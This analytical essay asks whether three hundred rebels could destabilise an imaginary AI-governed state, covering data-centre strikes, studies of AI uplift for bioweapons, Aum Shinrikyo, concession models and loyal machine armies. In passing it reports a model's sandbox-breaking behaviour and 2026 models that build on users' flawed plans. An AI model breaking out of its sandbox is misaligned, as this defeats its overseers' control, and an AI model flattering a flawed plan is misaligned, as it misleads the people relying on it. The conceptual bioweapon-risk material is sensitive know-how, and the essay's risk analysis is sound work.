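In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon rents computing to many companies and government departments. Its earlier software faults had caused outages around the world, but the drones appear to have caused only limited, local disruption, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Several large Emirati banks had trouble with their apps at the time, but it was unclear whether the strikes were the cause, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

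The damage lasted much longer than a typical software fault. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Amazon groups its data centres in each region into at least three separate zones, so customers can carry on if one fails. The war affected all three of its Emirati zones. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of them. It also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

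Having several sites in one country was therefore not enough, and many customers recovered because they could use computers abroad. The Emirates, which usually has strict rules about keeping data at home, let some organisations move theirs abroad. A government that ran its army on those computers would find such a move much harder to accept, because it would have to trust the host country.

The attacker was a state that sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles against the Emirates during the war. The three hundred rebels have a few dozen small drones, and a similar number of drones did no major damage to the military camp at Gao. The strikes in the Gulf are good evidence of how long a damaged site can stay out of service, but they give little reason to think rebels could damage one without better weapons from a foreign government.

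Data centres built for AI tend to be far larger than the ones Iran hit, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. If each of the imaginary state's ten million AI copies needs 200 watts, together they would need two gigawatts, at a cost of at least $100 billion, or a tenth of the country's annual output. To keep every copy running after losing any one site, the state would need 50 per cent more capacity if it had three sites, which would cost another $50 billion. With twenty sites, it would need only about 5 per cent more capacity, which would cost roughly $5 billion.

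It would then have to guard twenty sites instead of three. Lyammouri and Milnes suggested $2 million for one site. Even if each site needed fifty times that, protecting all twenty against drones would cost $2 billion, so spreading the computers out would still be far cheaper. Small sites may cost more to build and run for each copy, which would reduce the saving. Officials in the Emirates have discussed putting data centres underground and placing drone defences near them, but building underground would greatly increase the cost.

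A state without spare capacity would still not collapse if it lost a data centre. If one of twenty stopped working, half a million running copies of the AI would stop too, but the state could suspend tax audits to free capacity for the police. The model itself would survive because other sites would have it stored. Training a new model is harder to divide among distant sites than running an existing one, so a state that lost its largest site might keep its present AI but fall behind its foreign rivals. Meanwhile, the rebels could keep downloading better models for free.

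## Biological weapons and how much AI helps small groups

An epidemic could devastate the imaginary country without damaging its data centres. A contagious disease needs no large arsenal because every infected person can infect others, whereas killing ten times as many people with drones takes roughly ten times as many drones. If each person infects two more and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round, a hundred days later. Attackers who started by infecting ten people would reach the same number only about 17 days sooner.

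Epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, and many biological agents hardly spread between people. In 2001 someone posted anthrax, one such agent, to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. The catastrophe in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would need a disease both deadly and contagious, so much of the risk depends on whether AI could help a small group make one.

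### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for making a virus. The virus in the trial was harmless. 76 participants were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged their work did not know which group it came from.

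Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

AI may still have helped a little. The people who had it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. They also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked more often than the people without it. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The same analysis estimated that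 AI made completing all three core tasks only 1.32 times as likely. Multiplying the 1.4 figure across the three tasks would overstate this as almost a threefold increase.

Suppose ten groups each had a 0.1 per cent chance of success per year. If an uplift of 1.4 applied to a whole weapons project, the yearly risk from all ten would rise from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, or to 2.6 per cent at the top of the interval. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success was 36 per cent, and 73 per cent for a tripling.

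The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the separate tasks into a working whole, so the results don't mean that one novice in twenty could make a weapon. In other ways it was harder, because participants worked alone for at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined group could work together for years.

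### Why the models of 2025 helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing rather than reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 AI users who got that far, only 29 made choices that could have worked. Many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. The original count was 56 correct choices, and because only 12 people went on to complete the task, clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle. Those 12 are 41 per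 cent of the 29 who chose well. If better advice had let all 60 succeed at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Their colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that governments should not rely on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience to stop them. The trial partly supports this argument, because more than half of the people without AI managed one task that specialists had expected to be hard for beginners. But more than nine in ten failed to complete the core sequence, which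 supports the view that inexperience is still a barrier.

AI makes a much larger difference when all the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult written and programming problems in biology. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison is rather unfair to the experts, who could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. People may well learn to use the models better, which would increase the uplift even if the models stayed the same.

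No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so how much they help novices is unknown, though they probably help more than models did in 2025.

### What developers found in 2026

AI companies also test their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

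In June 2026 Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applied the protections as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve the team's chances of success.

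The most worrying result came from an exercise in which pairs made up of a biologist and someone skilled at using AI planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and reported the results in a system card published in September. This time the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Each exercise had only five or six pairs, so the rankings mean little, but the time saved is harder to dismiss.

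This kind of uplift matters because there are far more general biologists than specialists. Suppose the imaginary country has 100 people with the right specialism and 20,000 with general training in biology, and that the rest of the world has them in the same proportion. If one person in a million wants mass death, and biologists are no different from anyone else, the expected number of such people is about 0.016 among the world's specialists and about three among its general biologists. Those three could still fail or never try, but the danger would no longer depend on an exceptionally rare combination of skill and motive.

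Attempts to plan actual weapons with AI went less well. In June, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. In September, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design an agent capable of mass harm with Mythos 5.1, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The models' answers were too optimistic, rarely contained new ideas, and included mistakes that usually only knowledgeable users caught. The amateurs in the imaginary rebel group would therefore get less help from the same model than a trained biologist would.

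Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the verdict. Anthropic also sets the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to it among the year's changes. The company has a commercial interest in finding its product safe enough to sell, although it also published a good deal of evidence against itself. Because all these tests ended with a written plan, nobody knows whether the designs would have worked.

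Known attempts at misuse in 2026 also involved trained people. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. Drew Endy, a Stanford University biologist quoted in the summary, thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on the risk, but he expects this could change as developers build models specifically for biology.

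### Models without a gatekeeper

The public version of Anthropic's newest model blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations must apply for fuller access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such filters can fail through carelessness. Constantin (2026) reported one lapse that lasted eleven months in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that runs its own model can find and fix such a lapse, but nobody can add a filter to a copy that rebels have already downloaded.

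Developers can at least test an open-weight model before they release it. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that this version performed worse overall than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that spring, and only slightly better than other open models at biology. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The test assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, which is all the money the three hundred rebels have.

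This result is out of date, because freely downloadable models have improved a great deal since. If they trail in biology by the same four to eight months as in general ability, they would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and February 2027. The lag in biology could be different, since the four-to-eight-month estimate comes from tests of other skills.

Users can often undo the safeguards inside open models with a small amount of extra training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the main report. It describes removing dangerous material before a model learns from it as more promising. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biological material in the training data, but they did not test removing all of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers always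 test the worst version of a model that somebody else could make, as OpenAI tried to do.

Specialised biology models are another gap, because they can be quite small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 researchers used such models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. The researchers were experts with a good laboratory. Rebels could perhaps run a similar model, but they would still have to make and test its designs.

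### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

In 1990 Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, and 24 of his followers ran for the Japanese parliament, and all of them lost. The cult then turned to weapons of mass destruction. By the mid-1990s it had roughly ten thousand followers in Japan, assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and buildings where outsiders rarely disturbed it.

The cult's members released what they believed were deadly biological agents several times, with no known deaths. In the summer of 1993 they sprayed bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found that the bacteria were a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult's chemists were more successful, and their nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the attack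 on the Tokyo subway.

A good AI model would probably have removed some of these obstacles. The cult could have used it to catch its most basic scientific mistakes, explain results its members did not understand, and fill gaps between their specialities. The model could not have done the laboratory work or shown that the product was dangerous. The cult might have got past its first failure and then met another that AI could not solve.

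The cult's organisation was another obstacle. Asahara demanded absolute loyalty, and his followers murdered people who tried to leave, so it was risky to tell him that a project was going badly. Fear would not stop an AI adviser from reporting problems, but Anthropic found that its models in 2026 tended to build on a user's plan even when they had noticed flaws in it. Such a model might have given Asahara more confidence in a bad plan. Later models may not have this weakness, and a less fanatical group might ask better questions.

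The Japanese police were also slow to stop the cult. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected a local man whose wife the gas had left in a coma, and Aum attacked the subway two days before a planned police raid. An AI-governed state would probably have connected the smell, the purchases and the earlier deaths much sooner. But we can't estimate from one case how likely the next group is to fail. The three hundred rebels have far less money than Aum had, but they may have much better advice.

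### How a state could defend its people

Attackers can fail because they never get the materials they need. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a news item listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Anthropic has tested whether its models can get past the screening of such orders. They succeeded only occasionally, and the company doubts that the test is a good guide to what would work in reality. The imaginary state could screen every order placed with its own companies, but a supplier in another country might not screen at all.

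If an attack succeeds, the state gains most by detecting it early. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average until the state brings in measures that cut the average to 0.9. If the state acts when a thousand people are newly infected, those cases will lead to about 9,000 more before the outbreak dies out. If it acts 15 days later, after three more rounds of infection, it starts with 8,000 new cases, which will lead to about 72,000 more. A state with ten million AI copies could check hospital records and sewage samples every day and might well gain those 15 days. It would still need laboratories and clinics in places such as the border province, where an outbreak could otherwise spread for weeks before anyone tested for it.

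Vaccines come later. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but no Western government authorised a Covid-19 vaccine until December. An automated state might shorten some of that delay. An international campaign aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days, but in the simple calculation above, one case leads to a million new infections within that time.

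If machines delivered food, ran the power stations and patrolled the streets, an AI-governed state could also let almost everyone stay at home during an epidemic without running out of essentials, which no government could do in 2020. That would protect people even from a disease with no vaccine, as long as the rulers thought it worth doing.

None of these defences is enough alone. An analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defence. It argues that a government may be able to block a lone attacker by controlling information and materials, but must rely mostly on deterrence against a foreign state. Deterrence requires knowing who attacked, and a commission on biodefence, also listed by Homeland Security Newswire, warns that AI could help attackers design agents that are hard to trace. If so, a foreign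 government could attack the imaginary country and let it blame the three hundred rebels.

Defence on this scale is affordable. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The imaginary state could match the full £300 million with about 0.04 per cent of its annual output.

### Harm to people and harm to machines

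Governments have always had a selfish reason to control epidemics, because they need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A fully automated state would lose much of that reason, since it could survive the deaths of millions of its citizens. Its dictator might then spend little on clinics and a great deal on guarding data centres.

A state that still depended partly on people would be more vulnerable to a biological attack. If ten thousand technicians kept its robots and data centres running and a fifth of them fell ill at once, the machines would start to fail for lack of repairs. The government could reduce this danger by isolating the technicians early or training substitutes. It could do much less if foreign factories stopped making chips because their workers were ill.

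A contagious disease would be a particularly bad weapon for rebels, because it would leave most of the state they were fighting intact. Their own families might also die first if they live in a poor province, which usually has fewer doctors and which the state could isolate by closing the roads. The rebels could try to protect their supporters beforehand, but they would have to develop and test a vaccine and give it to thousands of people without any of them telling the police.

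Rebels could still threaten to release a disease, and the state might not know whether they had one. But the threat is hard to believe when the rebels would be among the disease's victims, and making it would give every government a reason to help hunt them down. These dangers might not deter a group that expected the world to end, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

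## Whether damage would make the state unstable

An epidemic or a long blackout could kill thousands of people in the imaginary country and leave the same rulers in charge. Harm brings political change only if it makes somebody act. Soldiers might stop obeying, people might stop working and paying taxes, the government might make concessions to the rebels to end the attacks, or a rival state might take advantage of the disorder. Loyal machines would do a lot to prevent mutinies and strikes, but they would have less influence on concessions or rival states.

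### Soldiers who refuse and workers who strike

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Crowds gathered to protect the lawmakers, who voted within three hours to cancel the decree. The soldiers fired no shots, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, credits both their restraint and the protesters' courage. Parliament later impeached the president.

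Governments have to consider this kind of refusal long before a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, points out that the risk of security forces defecting stops a government from doing too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. Workers have had similar leverage over governments. According to the essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, and modern states came to rely on their taxes and their willingness to fight.

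In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho draws on a theory that European elites accepted democracy in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their lives and factories. He thinks AI could greatly reduce both dangers, and therefore the elites' reason to support democracy.

*the window for political revolution is closing soon*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and argues that crowds could not win over robot guards and that strikers could not halt automated production. Even if the government paid everyone a basic income, the public could not stop it from cancelling the payments. The essay concludes that the chance of removing an unjust regime would fall to zero. This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the machines have no serious flaws and that the people who control them never turn on one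 another.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, uses military history to raise a similar worry. It argues that guns made large numbers of ordinary soldiers valuable, so rulers needed their support, but robots might end that dependence. The history is debatable, and one commenter pointed out that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracies had not followed.

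The essay also suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. The three hundred rebels might then do more damage than a million marchers. But damaging a machine doesn't persuade anyone to change sides, whereas a march can make a human guard doubt his orders.

### Whether robots could hold a hostile province

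One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks it overestimates robots. The commenter argues that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people to accept the government, and that robots are no better at this than soldiers are. No number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population, the commenter says, unless the state was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. The commenter also estimates, without giving a source, that governments lose between 5 and 20 per cent of such struggles. A government with a 10 per cent chance of losing each struggle would have a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one if it faced five. If AI cut the chance of losing each struggle to 1 per cent, the chance of losing at least one of the five would be about 5 per cent.

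Another commenter replied that a government that depended on robots and raw materials would only have to protect the places that supplied them, and would not need to be popular.

Nigeria's experience supports the sceptic. Between 2006 and 2009, militants in the oil-producing Niger Delta, who had considerable local support, cut the country's oil production by roughly a quarter. The army could not stop them, and production recovered after the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments in 2009. But Nigeria had too few soldiers to watch the whole delta, and some of its officials were involved in stealing the oil.

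The imaginary state could afford enough guards. An old rule of thumb in counter-insurgency calls for twenty security personnel per thousand residents. If the border province has two million people, that means 40,000 robots, which would cost $2 billion at $50,000 each, or 0.2 per cent of the country's annual output. The state could afford ten times as many. However, adding robots would not help them distinguish saboteurs from other residents, or settle what they were allowed to do to either group.

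The exception for expelling people also covers more cases than it seems to. If the mine ran without human workers, the state could close the surrounding area to everybody. It might have to move five thousand people, which would be a serious injustice but a far smaller one than emptying the province. China moved more than a million people to build the Three Gorges Dam. Long roads and power lines through inhabited country would be harder to protect, because the state could not clear everybody away from them.

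A third reader called the rulers' willingness to use such violence a "crux parameter", and much of the argument does seem to depend on it. The argument also depends on whether the rulers still need the people. Rulers who need them as workers, technicians or soldiers would ruin themselves by killing or expelling them on a large scale. Rulers who don't need them but refuse to commit mass murder may have to tolerate some sabotage or negotiate. If the rulers neither need the people nor care about them, the population has almost no leverage over the state, however much it hates the government.

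Automation reduces the rulers' need for people. It may also make them more willing to use violence, because they no longer have to find people who will carry it out. But it could also give them more enemies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens, and that AI systems cannot be motivated by the loyalty, honour and sense of sacrifice on which strong states have relied. The machines might obey perfectly without these feelings, but if they stopped obeying, the rulers could not appeal to their patriotism.

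### What a government would concede

Rebels who can't overthrow a state may still get something from it by threatening to hurt it. Suppose it costs the government S to suppress the rebels, and that despite its efforts there is a chance p that they carry out an attack that does damage D. If a deal would end the threat completely, the government should accept any deal that costs it less than

S + p × D.

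Suppose suppression costs $5 billion and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, the government should concede only what costs it less than $6 billion. If the chance is 20 per cent, it should concede anything that costs it less than $25 billion. Better AI would lower this limit by making suppression cheaper and attacks less likely to succeed. If suppression cost $1 billion and the chance of an attack were 1 per cent, the limit would be $2 billion.

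A government would refuse some demands even if it were certain of an attack. In the example, its limit would then be 105, but rulers who expected to lose their freedom or their lives along with power might count resigning as a loss of 1,000. The three hundred rebels want to remove the government, and threats probably wouldn't achieve that, although they might get the rebels money or self-rule for their province.

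The rebels also have to make the government believe them. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they have the weapon, and a 20 per cent chance that they would use it if they did, the combined chance is only 2 per cent and the limit is 7. The rebels could raise the government's estimate by demonstrating the weapon, but that would give investigators evidence and might lead the police to them. The government must also believe that a deal would stop the attack. If a deal ended the cost of suppression but cut the chance of an attack only from 20 to 15 per cent, it would be worth 10 to the government, instead of the 25 it would be worth if it removed the risk entirely.

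Other groups would be watching too. It might be worth giving up 10 units of value to satisfy one group, but if two more then demanded the same, satisfying all three would mean giving up 30.

North Korea, which people sometimes cite as evidence that small groups could bargain successfully, is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States has much stronger armed forces but has not overthrown the North Korean government, partly because a war could devastate South Korea and might now become nuclear. But North Korea has bargaining advantages that rebels may lack. It tested nuclear weapons openly six times between 2006 and 2017, so nobody doubts that it has them. Its main demand is that other countries not invade, and they give up little by agreeing. It also has a capital, diplomats and a territory it would lose if it attacked first, so other governments can expect it to hold back as long as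 they do.

A government can't easily retaliate against a hidden group, so the threat of punishment may not deter it. But hiding also makes it harder for the group to negotiate a deal, because the government can't check whether the group has destroyed its weapon, or whether its spokesman controls the other members or even belongs to the group. In Nigeria, militant leaders came forward, handed in weapons and accepted payment. Five people who communicate only through anonymous messages could not offer equally convincing assurance.

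If the rebels have leaders who can keep a promise, both sides have good reason to settle. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that fighting over a resource rarely makes sense if the defender can destroy it, because both sides do better by sharing it. Rebels who could shut a mine for years might therefore get the province a share of its income.

### What attacks have won in the past

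Terrorist groups have seldom achieved their aims. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. They achieved about three of their 42 policy aims (7 per cent). Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed. But the State Department's list is not a fair sample of all armed groups, because a group that won quickly and entered government would be less likely to appear on it.

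Abrahms (2012) compared campaigns against civilians with guerrilla campaigns against military targets. Governments were less likely to give in when attackers mainly targeted civilians, even after he controlled for the attackers' aims and the strength of both sides. But the armies in these campaigns were human, so the finding may not hold for a state with an army of machines.

Groups with modest demands succeed more often. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research, reports that groups with vast aims, such as a global caliphate, are less likely to gain anything. Nationalist, separatist, and left- or right-wing groups more often either win or join ordinary politics. The bargaining model predicts this, since a government loses less by granting one province self-rule than by being removed.

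None of these groups had a weapon that could kill millions of people, so their failures are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a group that did. If damage were 10,000 instead of 100, even a 1 per cent chance of an attack would raise the limit in the model from 6 to 105. A government might then concede a great deal, or it might spend almost any amount to find the group first.

### How a rival could use the damage

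Rebels who can't threaten the state themselves might weaken it enough for another country to attack. Suppose a neighbouring country would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 30 by fighting it, whether or not it won. If its chance of victory is 10 per cent, it expects a net loss of 20 and doesn't attack. If a cyberattack by rebels disrupts the state's defences and raises that chance to 40 per cent, the neighbour expects a net gain of 10. The neighbour would also have to attack before the state recovered, which might take only days if AI handled the repairs.

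One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argued that an outside power could get what it wanted by destroying an enemy's air defences and arms factories, without occupying any territory. Another replied that bombing can limit what a government does abroad but can't produce political change at home, because somebody still has to win the struggle on the ground. Both may be right, since a rival could leave the AI-governed state much weaker without removing its rulers. The three hundred would then still face those rulers, who would have fewer machines to protect them.

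### How attacks can strengthen a government

Attacks can also make a government more popular, which researchers call a rally effect. The best-known example is the American president's ninety per cent approval after September 2001, but that was unusual. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents in about thirty countries. It found that terrorism was associated with slightly more support for national leaders and institutions (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), more conservative views (0.131) and more hostility to outsiders (0.126). A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in support between people.

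Godefroidt found that the rally effect came largely from Americans rallying around President Bush after 2001, and that hardly any studies covered non-Western countries or attacks by non-Muslims. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) similarly found that much of the European evidence came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. A government can't count on becoming more popular after an attack, especially if people think it should have prevented the attack.

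Terrorism's effect on civil liberties is better established. *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) studied 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007 and found that terrorism weakened both civil liberties and political rights, more in some democracies than in others. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) examined 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. It found that more attacks made a state of emergency more likely, which generally brought substantially more repression. Governments declared fewer states of emergency in election years, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike them.

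*Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (Piazza and Walsh, 2009) found that repeated attacks led to more disappearances and killings by the authorities, but had no discernible effect on torture, political imprisonment or freedom of speech.

It is less clear whether good laws can prevent this. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) studied largely autocratic countries and found that governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them wide emergency powers. But *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) concluded that the attacks themselves, rather than constitutional limits or counter-terrorism laws, drove governments' responses.

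Repression may not stop the attacks. *Repression and Terrorism* (Piazza, 2015) compared nine types of repression in 149 countries between 1981 and 2006. The types that closed off peaceful ways to object increased domestic terrorism, while those meant to make terrorism harder or riskier had no discernible effect. AI might make the second kind work better, since police in that period could not watch everybody, but it would not remove the anger that the first kind creates.

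AI could also make emergency measures last longer. Keeping soldiers on the streets is expensive and tires them, so governments have had practical reasons to send them home. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and that this surveillance provides data for systems used to act against opponents in advance. If each serious attack had a 20 per cent chance of producing a permanent surveillance law, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one such law after ten attacks.

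### A dictatorship with loyal AI

A dictator whose AI did all the essential work would be the hardest ruler to pressure by harming the population. In the bargaining model, D is the damage as the ruler values it. If he cares about only a tenth of what his country suffers, damage of 100 counts as 10. With a 20 per cent chance of an attack, the most he would concede then falls from 25 to 7.

A ruler would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies an arrest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes a continual struggle in China over whether it is safer to punish too many innocent people or to miss too many opponents. Chinese leaders depend partly on local officials, who have strong incentives to keep unrest from showing up in their districts. AI administrators might report more honestly.

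A dictator's regime would be most fragile at the top. As a commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* pointed out, centralised rulers tend to silence critics, surround themselves with flatterers and leave succession unsettled, and AI would not necessarily cure any of this. If the dictator died, someone else would have to take command of his machines. Naming an heir would settle who, but would also give the heir a reason to remove him early. Serious damage by rebels might start a quarrel among the few people allowed to command the machines, even if it did not weaken the machines themselves.

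### A democracy with a monopoly on powerful AI

An attack can help bring down an elected government without endangering the state. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly two hundred people. Three days later the government lost an election, and its successor withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq. Many voters were angry because the government had blamed the wrong group, so the bombs alone may not have decided the result. Spain's courts and police kept working as before, and its constitution stayed in force.

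Elections let people remove a government that protects them badly, so they have less reason to remove the whole system. Elections also make rulers give more weight to harm to citizens, so a democracy may concede more than a dictatorship under the same threat. But a democracy's own leaders may use an attack to avoid being removed by voters. If the government has the only powerful AI in the country, there may be no other institution strong enough to stop them.

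Suppose each serious attack gives the government a 5 per cent chance of suspending elections permanently. After ten attacks, the chance that democracy has ended is about 40 per cent, even if the rebels never came close to taking power. In that case the state would have lost its constitution, though its army, police and borders might be more secure than before.

Much would depend on how the AI responded to an illegal order. South Korea's parliament had time to vote partly because the soldiers did not stop lawmakers from entering. Machines built to follow the president's orders until someone formally cancelled those orders could have sealed the building in minutes. If they had instead been built to uphold the constitution, they might have protected the lawmakers, but only if their designers had already settled who decides when the president and parliament disagree.

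### A state that is only half automated

A half-automated state could be less stable than one that relies entirely on people or entirely on machines. Its rulers still need people, but those people can see that they will soon be unnecessary. Soldiers who expect machines to replace them have less to lose by refusing an order and less reason to care whether the government survives.

People may not lose power in proportion to the jobs they lose to machines. If machines do 95 of the 100 jobs in a power station, but it can't run without the other five, those five workers can shut it down as effectively as all hundred could before. The workers' power could therefore disappear quite suddenly when machines learned the last few jobs. Even before then, it would be much easier for the government to pay five workers well or train substitutes for them than to do so for a hundred.

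The government may also run short of money in this period. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall sharply just as displaced workers need more help. Suppose the government collects $300 billion a year, half of it from taxes on wages, and automation eliminates two-fifths of those wages, so that it loses $60 billion. If ten million displaced people each need $8,000 a year, it has to find another $80 billion, for a total gap of $140 billion. Taxing AI companies' profits might cover the gap, but Carvalho thinks the government would have to strike a deal that gave those companies significant power over what it financed. A costly attack would then make the government more dependent on them, even if the public rallied behind the government.

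Bargaining would also become harder. A government could sincerely promise every citizen a generous income for life, but once it no longer needed them, nothing would force it or its successors to keep paying. People might therefore reject an offer they would accept if they could trust it. They would do better to ask for something the rulers could not easily take back, such as AI systems that obey the courts as well as the president and that several independent bodies can inspect.

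The rulers have the most reason to agree to limits while they still need soldiers and technicians. But Forethought expects competition to push armies towards autonomous systems that could obey a single person, and a serious rebel attack could give the government another reason to adopt them quickly. If the government replaced its last human soldiers in response, before agreeing to any limits, the rebels would have helped to end the population's best chance to demand them.
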